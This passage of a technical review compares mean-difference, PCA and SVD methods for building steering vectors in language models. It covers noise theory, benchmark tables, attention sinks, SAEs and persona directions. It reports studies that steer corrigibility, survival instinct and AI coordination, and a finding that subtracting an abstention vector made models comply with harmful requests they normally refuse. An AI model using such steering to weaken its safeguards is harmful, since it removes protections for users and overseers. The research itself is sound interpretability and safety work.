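Its top eigenvector lies about 32 degrees from the concept axis. Centred difference PCA would be about 75 degrees away, and the mean difference would still be exactly on the axis. In general, an uncentred SVD vector lies between μ and the main directions of the noise, and is close to μ only when ‖μ‖² is large compared with the noise.

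### When centred PCA finds the concept anyway

Researchers still use centred difference PCA, although the model seems to rule it out. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) includes it among five standard ways of computing a steering vector. The paper's main scores are averages over these methods, so they don't show how well centred PCA works by itself.

Centred PCA can still find a concept that is stronger in some pairs than in others. Let the shift in pair i be sᵢμ, where sᵢ averages 1 and has variance τ². This variation adds τ²μμᵀ to Σ, and centring keeps it because centring removes only the average shift. In the worked example, the variance along the concept axis becomes 1 + 9τ², which is greater than 8 when τ is above 0.88. The concept's strength would have to vary a lot, with some pairs showing almost none of it and others twice the average.

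Better pairing lowers this requirement. Suppose the second entries of the two texts in each pair have a correlation of 0.9. The variance of their difference then falls from 8 to 0.8, below the variance of 1 on the concept axis, so centred difference PCA returns the concept axis even with τ = 0. Pooled PCA still fails because the variance is 2.75 on the concept axis and 4 on the second axis. Centred difference PCA can therefore fail on loosely matched pairs even if it works well on closely matched ones.

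The choice of method sometimes matters little. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) uses the mean difference and cites earlier work on sentiment in which PCA and the mean difference gave similar vectors. The model predicts this agreement whenever the concept is the largest source of variation in the matrix, which may well be the case for a set of short, similar sentences that are either positive or negative.

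### Small samples

The analysis so far has assumed exact matrices. With few pairs and thousands of dimensions, even a method that uses the right matrix can estimate the concept direction poorly.

The simplest case is isotropic noise, which has the same variance σ² in every direction. Two numbers then determine the accuracy:

ℓ = ‖μ‖²/σ²

γ = dimensions/pairs

The first measures the strength of the concept relative to the noise in a single direction, and the second how scarce the data is. A convenient score is the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and μ, which is 1 for a perfect direction and 0 for a perpendicular one.

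The mean difference equals μ plus the average of the noise. Averaging over n pairs reduces the noise variance in each direction to σ²/n, so the squared length of the remaining noise, summed over all dimensions, is about σ²γ. In many dimensions, this noise is almost perpendicular to μ. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared cosine is

‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + σ²γ) = 1/(1 + γ/ℓ)

For uncentred difference SVD, the squared cosine is

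(1 − γ/ℓ²) / (1 + γ/ℓ)

if ℓ is greater than √γ, and zero otherwise. SVD is thus always less accurate than the mean under these assumptions, and below the threshold it finds nothing.

This formula comes from random matrix theory. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, study what happens to the singular vectors of a simple matrix when one adds random noise to it. For normally distributed noise, their squared cosine for the right singular vector is

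1 − (c + θ²) / (θ²(θ² + 1))

where c is the number of rows divided by the number of columns, and θ is the singular value of the signal on a scale set by the noise. For pair differences, c = 1/γ and θ² = ℓ/γ, and substituting these gives the formula above. Their condition θ > c^(1/4) becomes ℓ > √γ. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi prove the result in the limit of large matrices, so for a few dozen pairs it is an approximation.

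The same formula applies to pooled PCA if the two texts in each pair vary independently. Pooling doubles the number of rows, which halves γ, but it also weakens the signal, which halves ℓ. In terms of the original γ and ℓ, the squared cosine becomes (1 − 2γ/ℓ²)/(1 + γ/ℓ), with a threshold at ℓ = √(2γ).

With 72 pairs and 3,584 dimensions (the width of Gemma-2-9B), γ is 49.8, and the threshold is 7.1 for uncentred SVD and 10.0 for pooled PCA.

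| Concept strength ℓ | Mean difference | Uncentred difference SVD | Pooled PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

For a weak concept, even the mean difference is a poor estimate, with a squared cosine of 0.09, or an angle of 72 degrees. At ℓ = 50, all three methods are about 45 degrees from the true direction, and the choice between them hardly matters. The noise in a single pair is still far larger than the concept because it adds up over 3,584 dimensions, so a single pair difference would have a squared cosine of only about 0.014 with μ.

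More pairs help SVD most when the concept is weak. At ℓ = 5, SVD needs at least 144 pairs to recover any of the concept direction. Panickssery and colleagues compute their vectors from datasets of 290 to 1,000 pairs. With 1,000 pairs and the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2-7B-Chat, the squared cosines at ℓ = 5 are 0.55 for the mean and 0.46 for SVD. Wu and colleagues have only 72 texts per class but use one row per token, so their matrices have many more rows. But tokens from the same text resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of independent examples.

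The mean's advantage comes from the labels. The top right singular vector is also an average of the pair differences, weighted by the corresponding column of U. SVD estimates these weights from the noisy data, while the mean weights every pair equally. Equal weights are right under the model's assumption that every pair contains the same shift.

SVD can do better than the mean difference when some labels are wrong. If a quarter of the 72 pairs have the positive and negative texts swapped, their shifts cancel those of another quarter, and the mean difference shrinks to half of μ. At ℓ = 50, its squared cosine falls from 0.50 to 0.20, while SVD's stays at 0.49 because SVD can give the swapped pairs negative weights. This is also why a principal component suited Burns and colleagues' unlabelled pairs.

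Isotropic noise is the most favourable case for SVD and PCA. The error of the mean difference depends on the total noise divided by the number of pairs, so it approaches zero as pairs are added. When a few directions dominate the noise, SVD and PCA must also separate μ from the largest of them, and adding pairs doesn't make that direction smaller. With 72 pairs from the worked example, the mean difference would have a squared cosine of about 0.99 with the concept axis, while pooled PCA would probably still point along the other axis.

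### The mean difference as the best constant shift

Im and Li justify the mean difference in another way, without assuming anything about the shape of the noise. They ask which single vector v, added to every negative activation, brings it closest to its positive partner. Their measure is the average squared distance,

L(v) = E‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖²

They prove that for any distribution of contrast pairs with finite means, the minimiser of L is the mean difference, v = E[h⁺ − h⁻]. The proof uses the derivative of L, 2v − 2E[h⁺ − h⁻], which is zero only at this v. Since L is convex, that point is its minimum.

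Writing the difference as μ + ε gives a second proof, which also shows how much worse any other vector is:

E‖μ + ε − v‖² = E‖ε‖² + 2E[ε]ᵀ(μ − v) + ‖μ − v‖² = tr Σ + ‖μ − v‖²

The middle term is zero because the noise averages to zero, and tr Σ is the sum of the noise variances. The last term reaches its minimum of zero when v = μ.

In the worked example, tr Σ is 9. Without steering, the error is 9 + 9 = 18, and steering with the mean difference halves it to 9. A unit-length principal component along the concept axis gives an error of 13, and tripling it lowers the error to 9, the same as the mean difference. A unit-length component along the other axis gives 19, which is worse than no steering, and tripling it raises the error to 27.

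No constant vector can remove the remaining error, tr Σ. This fits Braun's finding that steering is more reliable when the pair differences point in similar directions. The differences may disagree because they are noisy, in which case more pairs will improve the estimate of μ, or because the right shift depends on the input, in which case even a perfect estimate will steer badly. Braun interprets low agreement in the second way, as a sign that adding a constant vector approximates the behaviour poorly.

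The theorem is about distances between activations at one layer, and its connection to the model's output is less direct. One might object that squared distance treats all directions alike, although some affect the output much more than others. This turns out not to matter if the rest of the model responds linearly. If a matrix J describes that response, the average squared error in the output is

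E‖J(h⁺ − h⁻ − v)‖² = tr(JΣJᵀ) + ‖J(μ − v)‖²

and v = μ still minimises it. The result can fail for other reasons:

- The later layers are not linear, which matters most for large shifts.
- The theorem covers a multiplier of exactly 1. Im and Li's experiments try values up to 3, at which the vector goes well past the average positive activation.
- The average is over the true distribution. With few pairs, a filtered or shortened version of the sample mean may be closer to μ than the sample mean itself.
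- In use, researchers steer whatever activations the model produces, including ones that are already positive.

Im and Li tested the last case. They selected the test questions on which the unsteered model already preferred the target answer and measured how steering changed that answer's average probability. The mean difference lowered it on all seven behaviours, including by 44 percentage points for corrigibility and 53 for survival instinct. PCA of the differences lowered it by 1 point for corrigibility and raised it by 6 for survival instinct. Using a trained classifier's weights as the steering vector raised it on all seven, by 1 to 12 points. Im and Li conclude that the objective does not account for examples that are already positive, so a vector that is best for moving negative examples can harm positive ones.

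The size of the loss is hard to reconcile with the main results, though. With either sign of the pooled PCA vector, the model chose the corrigible answer on 62% of the questions, which suggests that roughly this share started out positive. If those questions had lost 44 points on average, the overall average could be at most about 72%, even if every other question reached 100%, but Im and Li report 86%. They may have used a different strength or a different set of questions for the two tables.

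### The test on seven behaviours

Im and Li's main experiment uses multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which shows the target behaviour. They steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model at layer 13. The seven behaviours include coordinating with other AI systems, accepting correction, refusing requests, and "one-boxing" in Newcomb's problem, a decision-theory puzzle. The score is the average probability of the target answer. They used validation data to choose the multiplier separately for adding and subtracting the vector.

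The next table gives both scores for each method. A good vector should score high on the first and low on the second. The unsteered scores, available for four of the behaviours, come from Panickssery and colleagues, whose setup Im and Li follow.

| Behaviour | Unsteered | Mean difference, added / subtracted | PCA of differences, added / subtracted | Pooled PCA, added / subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
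| Coordination with other AIs | 30 | 68.9 / 13.9 | 46.7 / 24.3 | 46.9 / 35.1 |
| Corrigibility | 64 | 85.7 / 24.3 | 64.3 / 51.5 | 63.9 / 63.1 |
| One-boxing | – | 65.1 / 31.9 | 50.8 / 41.3 | 50.5 / 41.2 |
| Refusal | 74 | 87.5 / 23.3 | 64.5 / 63.0 | 64.9 / 63.7 |
| Self-awareness | – | 64.9 / 14.4 | 36.2 / 32.6 | 35.9 / 32.9 |
| Survival instinct | 34 | 61.7 / 22.1 | 54.5 / 33.7 | 54.8 / 33.6 |
| Wealth seeking | – | 63.8 / 28.2 | 53.7 / 44.2 | 53.9 / 44.1 |

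The mean difference works best on every behaviour, both when added and when subtracted. On average, the gap between adding and subtracting the vector is 49 percentage points for the mean difference, 11 for PCA of differences and 8 for pooled PCA. The classifier, which is not in the table, has a gap of 23 points. The test sets are probably small, since all the accuracies that Im and Li report are even-numbered percentages, as they would be with 50 questions. A lead of 20 points or more is too large for a few questions to explain, but on survival instinct the mean difference is only 7 points ahead of PCA when added.

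Some of the PCA vectors had almost no effect compared with the unsteered model. For corrigibility, the model scores 63.9% with the pooled PCA vector added, 63.1% with it subtracted, and 64% without steering. For refusal, each PCA vector gives nearly the same score whether it is added or subtracted. These scores are about ten points below Panickssery and colleagues' unsteered score, so the two papers may have used different questions or prompts, and small differences between their results mean little.

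By contrast, the PCA vectors changed the answers on survival instinct and coordination. Adding the pooled PCA vector raised the survival instinct score from about 34% to 55%. Subtracting it left the score at 34%, although subtracting a vector that represented the behaviour should have lowered the score.

One possible explanation is the answer letter. Panickssery and colleagues note that in this format the activations always separate by whether the last token is "A" or "B". Let λ be the difference in activations between the two letters. If the positive answer is A in half of the pairs and B in the other half, the pair differences are μ + λ and μ − λ, plus noise. λ cancels in the mean difference, but the letter adds λλᵀ to Σ and ¼λλᵀ to W. If the letter is the largest source of variation, both PCA versions return its direction. Steering along that direction would raise the probability of one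 letter on every question, which pulls the average probability of the target answer towards 50%.

This would explain why the two PCA versions have almost the same scores on five behaviours, and why the survival instinct score rises towards 50% but doesn't fall. It can't be the whole explanation, because the two versions' scores for coordination and corrigibility differ by 11 or 12 points when the directions are subtracted, so they must have found different directions for those behaviours. Im and Li did not test whether their components track the answer letter.

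### Were the steering strengths comparable?

Im and Li's PCA vectors were never longer than 3, while the mean difference could reach three times its natural length. They don't report the natural length, so the size of the mismatch is unknown. They do attribute the classifier's lower scores to its much shorter vector, a problem that a larger multiplier could fix.

The open-ended test provides better evidence that the PCA vectors were too short. Im and Li used only multipliers of 1 and −1 in this test, and GPT-4 scored how strongly each response showed the behaviour. For self-awareness, both PCA versions scored 9.00 in both directions. For refusal, PCA of differences scored 4.54 when added and 4.58 when subtracted, close to the 4.62 that Panickssery and colleagues report for their unsteered model. Adding or subtracting a vector of length one apparently had no visible effect on these responses.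 The mean difference scored 10 when added but also 9.6 when subtracted, so it was long enough to change the responses but did not control their direction well.

A fairer test would give the vectors equal lengths. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) does this for vectors built from the principal directions of centred pair differences. It aligns the signs of the leading directions, adds them together with weights based on how much variance each explains, and rescales the result at each layer:

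v = ‖μ‖ z/‖z‖

Here z is the weighted sum and ‖μ‖ is the length of the mean difference at that layer. With one direction, this amounts to a principal component scaled to length ‖μ‖.

If a component lies at an angle φ to the mean difference μ, scaling it to length ‖μ‖ moves the activation only ‖μ‖cos φ towards the concept. To match the mean difference along μ, the component would need a length of ‖μ‖/cos φ, and it would then also push the activation sideways by ‖μ‖tan φ. At 75 degrees, the angle for centred difference PCA in the example with correlated noise, the vector would have to be almost four times as long as the mean difference, and it would mostly change the activation in ways unrelated to the concept.

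For corrigibility, Im and Li's plots show that both PCA vectors point in the wrong direction. Im and Li project the positive and negative activations onto each steering vector, and the two classes separate clearly along the mean difference and the classifier's vector, but not along either PCA vector. For PCA of differences, the classes differ along a line almost perpendicular to the steering vector, so a larger multiplier would have strengthened the vector's effects without turning it towards corrigibility. Im and Li show such plots only for this behaviour. For the other six, the scores alone don't show whether the direction was poor or the steering was too weak.

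## What the leading directions of real activations represent

PCA and SVD recover a concept only if it outweighs the other variation in the matrix. In real models, that other variation depends on whether the rows are single activations, differences between activations, or finished steering vectors, so each type of row gives a different kind of leading direction.

### Raw activations and a few very large coordinates

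In raw activations, the first component often reflects a few unusual tokens and has little to do with what the text is about. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examined ten models, usually at the middle layer. The first component accounted for 69% of the variance in Gemma-2-9B, 97% in GPT-2 and 99.9% in Qwen2.5-7B.

The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values that early layers write into a few coordinates of the residual stream at a few tokens, most often the first token of the text. These tokens act as attention sinks. An attention head must distribute a fixed total weight across the tokens it can attend to, and when none of them is relevant, it can put most of the weight on a sink, where the weight has little effect. The large values are mostly the same regardless of the text.

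A few such tokens are enough to determine the first component, because variance grows with the square of distance. Suppose that a share p of the tokens is shifted by a distance L along one direction, and that the activations otherwise have a total variance of T. The shift adds a variance of

p(1 − p)L²

along that direction. In GPT-2, 1.4% of tokens had unusually large activations. With p = 0.014, a shift 48 times as long as √T adds about 32T, which is 97% of the new total. The other 98.6% of the tokens, which contain nearly all the text, are left with 3% of the variance.

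The effect varies with the model and the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token reduced the first component's share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%, because other tokens also have massive activations. In Pythia-1.4B it was 93 to 94% at layers 3 and 12, but only 11% at the last layer.

Positive-only and pooled PCA are the steering baselines most affected by this problem, especially when each token has its own row. If the rows include the affected tokens, PCA may return nearly the same vector for every concept. Methods that use only the last token of each text mostly avoid the problem. Taking differences between paired tokens at the same position also mostly avoids it, because two texts that start with the same token have identical activations at that token.

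The first token can also distort the mean difference. If the positive texts average 100 tokens and the negative ones 80, first tokens make up 1% of the positive rows and 1.25% of the negative rows. With the shift from the GPT-2 example, this mismatch alone would add a vector of length 0.12√T to the mean difference. Leaving out the first token, or using texts of similar length for both classes, prevents this.

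### How much 64 components can reconstruct

Delisle and Tan also compared PCA with SAEs on the variance outside the first component, which carries most of the information about the text. They reconstructed each activation from 64 coefficients in three ways. Fixed PCA used the next 64 components for every token. Adaptive PCA used the 64 components with the largest coefficients for each token. The SAE used up to 64 directions per token from a learned dictionary, which had 3,072 entries for GPT-2. The table gives the share of variance that each method failed to reconstruct.

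| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

The SAE had the lowest error in every model, even though it also had to reconstruct the first component with its 64 coefficients. No fixed set of 64 directions can do better than PCA on the data PCA was fitted to. The high error of fixed PCA therefore means that these activations don't lie close to any 64-dimensional subspace, and that different tokens need different directions. In GPT-2, choosing the components separately for each token lowered the error from 0.54 to 0.36. The rest of the gain came from the SAE's dictionary, which has more directions than the activations have dimensions, and whose directions need not be at right angles.

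A concept that appears in only a few tokens adds little to the total variance, so it may be missing from the leading components. An SAE can still have a dictionary entry for it. But good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good steering, and on AxBench SAEs steered less well than the mean difference.

The first component can also make a reconstruction look much better than it is. The SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. A PCA baseline that explains a high share of the variance in raw activations may have captured little more than the attention sinks.

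### Differences between activations

Taking the difference between positive and negative activations removes much of what they have in common. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi et al., 2026) used an SAE to split such differences into separate concepts, then replaced the SAE with SVD to see whether the simpler method would do as well.

They used two datasets. In one, the positive texts were biomedical questions and answers from PubMedQA, and the negative texts were general instructions and responses. In the other, the positive texts were unsafe responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the negative texts were safe ones. From each positive token's activation, they subtracted the most similar activation in a batch of negative tokens. They did not centre the differences, so the method amounts to uncentred difference SVD on matched tokens. They kept the top 16 singular vectors, to match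 the 16 directions of their small SAE, and tried each with both signs, for a total of 32 candidates.

Each candidate then went through the same selection. Hiramatsu and colleagues steered the model with it, and a language model judge compared the steered and unsteered responses and described the added concept. Other judgements tested whether the concept was relevant to the positive dataset and whether the description fitted new responses. A final vote removed duplicates.

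To score the surviving vectors, Hiramatsu and colleagues used each one to steer responses to 128 further instructions. For each instruction, a judge named the most prominent concept that steering had introduced. A vector's score is the average similarity between these names, measured with text embeddings, so it is high if the vector introduces the same concept across instructions. The number of surviving vectors is in brackets.

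| Dataset | Model and depth | Mean difference | SAE | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | Qwen2.5-7B, halfway | 0.185 | 0.331 (4) | 0.396 (4) |
| PubMedQA | Qwen2.5-7B, three quarters | 0.205 | 0.329 (4) | 0.452 (3) |
| PubMedQA | Llama-3.1-8B, halfway | 0.176 | 0.455 (2) | 0.554 (5) |
| PubMedQA | Llama-3.1-8B, three quarters | 0.143 | 0.406 (4) | 0.325 (1) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Qwen2.5-7B, halfway | 0.504 | 0.438 (7) | 0.384 (7) |
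| PKU-SafeRLHF | Qwen2.5-7B, three quarters | 0.241 | 0.423 (5) | 0.446 (4) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-3.1-8B, halfway | 0.193 | 0.551 (6) | 0.373 (4) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-3.1-8B, three quarters | 0.155 | 0.291 (4) | 0.385 (1) |

SVD scored higher than the SAE in five of the eight settings. One of these wins is weak because it depends on a single vector that inserted the word "online". A vector that always inserts the same word gets a high consistency score even if it has no practical use.

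The selection process also accounts for some of the scores. When Hiramatsu and colleagues replaced the SAE's directions with 16 randomly chosen differences, those that survived selection beat the mean difference in five of the seven settings where any survived. SVD beat these random vectors in five of the seven settings, and the SAE beat them in six. Across all eight settings, 36 of the SAE's 128 candidates survived, compared with 29 of SVD's 256 and 13 of the 128 random ones.

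The mean difference's low scores don't mean that it steers badly. On PubMedQA it introduced different biomedical topics depending on the instruction, including mouse models, immune signalling and clinical studies, which is reasonable for a vector that represents the whole difference between biomedical and general text. In the one setting where it scored above the averages of both other methods, it introduced a narrower topic, cyberattacks.

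SVD and the SAE found different concepts. On PubMedQA, both found cell signalling and disease, but SVD also returned climate change, neural networks and environmental damage. On the unsafe responses, the SAE's directions mostly represented harmful topics such as hacking, explosives and human trafficking, while many of SVD's directions represented safety precautions, legal compliance or empathy. This may be because Hiramatsu and colleagues tried SVD's directions with both signs, and reversing a direction that leads from safe to unsafe text should make the output more cautious. They did not reverse the SAE's directions, which the SAE can combine only with positive weights.

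The methods differed most when Hiramatsu and colleagues added dimensions. They did this in one setting, the unsafe responses with Qwen2.5-7B at half depth.

| Dimensions | SAE survivors | SVD survivors | SAE score | SVD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 | 7 | 0.438 | 0.384 |
| 32 | 8 | 8 | 0.478 | 0.375 |
| 64 | 18 | 7 | 0.538 | 0.346 |
| 128 | 33 | 11 | 0.559 | 0.348 |

A larger SAE found more specific concepts. With 64 dimensions, it had separate directions for malware, denial-of-service attacks and software vulnerabilities. SVD's concepts did not become more specific, and going from 16 to 64 dimensions added 96 candidates without increasing the number of survivors. This is because the first 16 singular vectors stay the same when more are computed, and each new vector describes only some of the variation left over from the earlier ones. A larger SAE is trained from scratch, so it can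 replace one broad direction with several narrow ones.

SVD can also be applied after an SAE. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) express the activations for matched English and Hindi or Spanish sentences as combinations of learned dictionary entries, and keep only the entries linked to the target language. They then take the SVD of the differences at each layer, and use the drops between successive singular values to help decide how many directions to keep and which layers to steer. Because the entries were already selected for language, the leading directions can't show what would dominate the raw differences.

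### SVD of a set of steering vectors

The rows of the matrix can also be steering vectors, in which case SVD looks for a direction they share. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* to test whether a model has one general direction for abstention, which means declining to answer because it lacks a reliable answer.

Lim and colleagues computed a mean difference vector between unanswerable and answerable questions for each of three datasets. The unanswerable questions in SQuAD2 come with a text that lacks the answer, those in UMWP are mathematical problems with no solution, and those in FalseQA have false premises. Lim and colleagues scaled the three vectors to length one, so that a longer vector would not give its dataset more weight, and stacked them as the rows of a matrix. They took the top right singular vector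 without centring, and chose its sign so that it pointed the same way as the three vectors on average.

The first component accounted for 55 to 67% of the total squared singular values in the three main models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. These figures need a baseline, because SVD returns a leading component even for unrelated vectors. For three vectors of length one that all have the same cosine c with one another, the first component's share is

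(1 + 2c)/3

Three perpendicular vectors would therefore give 33%, and three identical ones 100%. A share of 55% corresponds to a cosine of about 0.33, and 67% to about 0.5. Both cosines fall within the range of 0.24 to 0.57 that Lim and colleagues measured between the datasets' vectors. The vectors have a good deal in common, but much of each is specific to its dataset.

The shared direction was closer to each dataset's vector than those vectors generally were to one another. Its cosine similarity was 0.71 to 0.88 with the SQuAD2 and FalseQA vectors and 0.60 to 0.78 with the unsolvable mathematics vector.

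SVD was unnecessary for finding this direction, because the plain average of the three vectors had a cosine of at least 0.99 with the SVD direction. When all the vectors point in broadly similar directions, SVD gives them all positive weights, and if every pair has the same positive cosine, the two directions are identical. SVD would be useful if some vectors pointed the opposite way and cancelled others in the average. Centred PCA would have described only how the datasets differ.

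The shared direction strongly affected whether the models abstained. Lim and colleagues tested it on answerable questions that the unsteered models had tried to answer, so the abstention rate without steering was zero. Adding the vector raised the rate to between 78 and 100% on the three original datasets, while a random vector of the same length raised it to at most 13%. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions not used to compute the vector, adding the vector raised the rate to between 88 and 93%. On unanswerable questions, subtracting the vector reduced abstention from 100% to between 1 and 41%, depending on the model and dataset, while the random vector reduced it only to between 56 and 95%.

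The transfer to TriviaQA is good evidence that the direction isn't tied to the format of one dataset. But the direction may represent a general tendency to withhold answers, regardless of whether the model knows them. The TriviaQA questions were answerable, and the steered models denied simple facts, such as that someone had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. Most of Qwen3.5-9B's abstentions on the original datasets were partial, meaning that the model rejected the question but still gave an answer. Subtracting the vector also made all three models comply with harmful requests that they normally refuse, although the vector came only from harmless questions.

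### PCA of persona vectors

PCA can show how hundreds of steering vectors differ from one another. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied it to the characters a chat model can play. They instructed three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to act as each of 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a bard. Each model answered 240 questions as each character, under five different instructions. For each character, they averaged the activations over the responses in which the model played the character well enough. They then subtracted the average over all characters and ran PCA.

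The first component ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan, to roles that resemble a chat assistant, such as the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant. Lu and colleagues did not include the model's ordinary assistant persona in the roles used for PCA, but they projected it onto the components. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the persona was 0.03 from the nearer end of the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the next nine.

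This first component was very similar across the three models. The roles' positions along it had a correlation above 0.92 between any two models. The later components were less consistent. In Qwen and Llama, the second ran from collective beings, such as a swarm or a hive, to individuals, but in Gemma it ran from informal to systematic roles. The third had a correlation of only 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and neither model's version resembled Gemma's.

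Centring helps here because every role vector contains whatever is common to all the responses, and subtracting the average removes it. This leaves the differences between characters, which Lu and colleagues wanted to study. With contrast pairs for a single concept, the same step would remove the concept, because the differences within the pairs all share it.

Lu and colleagues found the direction with PCA but used a mean difference for their main steering experiments. Their "Assistant Axis" is the default assistant's average activation minus the average of the role vectors. Its cosine with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. The two directions worked equally well for steering, but they recommend the mean difference because the first component might represent something else in another model.

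Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on a character completely. The unsteered Gemma introduced itself as an AI called Judge LawBot when asked to act as a judge and say who it was, while the steered Gemma spoke as the gavel and the scale of justice. Strong steering in this direction often produced a mystical style, regardless of the role.

The first component also depends on which vectors go into the matrix. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 character traits, the first component ran from conscientious and calm traits to impulsive and flippant ones. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) used 385 pairs of opposite traits, such as warm and cold, in Qwen2.5-7B. The first component, with 37% of the variance, represented intellectual competence, and the second, with 22%, represented warmth.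 In the 1960s, psychologists found the same two dimensions in people's judgements of personality.

The sign of each trait vector in that study is arbitrary, since one can subtract cold from warm or warm from cold. Geng and colleagues argue that reversing a pair changes only the sign of its score on a component. This is exactly true for uncentred SVD. In PCA, the reversal also changes the mean that is subtracted, though with 385 traits a single reversal makes little difference. Geng and colleagues did not steer with the components, so their results describe how the trait vectors are arranged but don't show that the model uses these two axes.

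Other researchers use such components to detect behaviour. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) runs centred PCA on vectors for deceptive or sycophantic (flattering) personas and their honest counterparts. It then compares three detectors: the mean difference, the projection onto the first component, and a small classifier trained on the first three components.

### What orthogonality does to the components

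PCA and SVD require every component to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, but nothing requires a model's concepts to be at right angles to each other. Suppose that half the rows of a matrix point along a concept a and the other half along a concept b, with equal lengths and an angle of 60 degrees between them. The two singular vectors then point along

a + b and a − b

The first component is 30 degrees from each concept, so steering with it strengthens both. Steering with the second strengthens one concept and weakens the other. Neither component represents a single concept, even though the data contains only the two concepts.

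If a is three times as common as b, the first component moves to within about 10 degrees of a. The second component must be perpendicular to the first, so it is about 40 degrees from b. If the concepts are perpendicular and equally strong, any two perpendicular directions in their plane fit equally well, and small random variations in the sample determine which ones SVD returns.

Later components are therefore harder to interpret than the first, which doesn't have to be orthogonal to an earlier one. This may be one reason the three models in Lu and colleagues' study agreed on the first component but not on the third. In the abstention study, the vectors for unsolvable mathematics and false premises overlap with the shared direction, so the second and third components can't be those vectors. They can only describe contrasts between the datasets.

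### Variance and influence on the output

PCA ranks directions by variance, but a direction's effect on the output depends on the later layers, which PCA doesn't use. A small steering step αv changes the output by roughly αJv, where J is the response matrix of the later layers. The variance along v is vᵀCv, where the covariance matrix C is computed from the activations alone. A direction can therefore have a large variance and a small effect, or the reverse.

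For example, suppose that activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, and that moving one unit changes the output by 0.01 along the first and by 1 along the second. PCA ranks the first direction higher because its variance is 100, compared with 1 for the second. But a steering step along the second direction changes the output 100 times as much as a step of the same length along the first.

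Delisle and Tan provide some evidence from real models. They took the SAE features most closely aligned with the first component of the raw activations and removed either the part of the features' contribution that lies along that component or the rest of it. The table shows how much each removal raised the model's prediction loss, the error that training minimises.

| Model | First component's share of variance | Loss from removing the part along it | Loss from removing the rest |
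|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82% | 0.13 | 1.24 |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 0.83 | 1.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6.11 | 0.66 |

In Pythia-70M and GPT-2, removing the part of the activations along the first component did less damage than removing the rest, even though that part had far more variance. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing it did much more damage than removing the rest. The features differ in number and strength between models, so the sizes of the losses are only roughly comparable, but they clearly don't follow from the shares of variance.

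The large loss in Qwen2.5-7B doesn't make its first component a useful steering vector either. The model relies on its attention sinks, so disturbing them worsens its predictions on any kind of text. The persona directions are more useful. All the components of Lu and colleagues' role vectors together explained only 19 to 34% of the variance in ordinary chat responses, yet steering along the first one changed how the model identified itself.

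## Results on AxBench and later tests of its concepts

The variance a direction explains is a poor predictor of how it changes the text, so the useful test of PCA is to steer with it and rate the output. AxBench, by Wu and colleagues, did this for 500 concepts, comparing PCA and LAT with the mean difference, trained vectors, SAEs, fine-tuning and prompting. PCA ranked near the bottom.

### How AxBench scores a method

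The concepts come from Neuronpedia, a website with machine-written descriptions of the features (dictionary entries) in public SAEs. The concepts cover topics in ordinary text as well as kinds of code and mathematics. Because each concept began as the description of an SAE feature, the SAE has a candidate vector for it without further training. But the descriptions are sometimes inaccurate, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have lowered the SAEs' scores.

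The methods that need data use 144 examples per concept, half of them positive, and Wu and colleagues test four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The steered model then answers ten everyday instructions from AlpacaEval, a general collection of user requests that have nothing to do with the concept. A language model, GPT-4o mini, rates each response 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it contains the concept (C), whether it addresses the instruction (I), and whether it is fluent (F). The score of the response is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

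score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

and it is zero if any rating is zero.

In one test with this scoring system, Jørgensen and Hansen steered Gemma-2-9B with an SAE feature for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score was 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. In another test, they used a feature for China and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. The model wrote a guide to Beijing. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, and the 0 made the whole score 0.

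The harmonic mean gives zero to both the guide to Beijing and an unsteered response that ignores the concept but is otherwise perfect. An ordinary average would give them 1.0 and 1.33, so a method could score well by changing nothing.

A response can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Responses that pass all three tests score between 1 and 2, and all others score 0, so a method's average limits what share of its responses could have passed. PCA's average of 0.105 means that between 5 and 11% of its responses passed. The range is 12 to 24% for the mean difference, which averaged 0.239, and 45 to 89% for prompting, which averaged 0.894.

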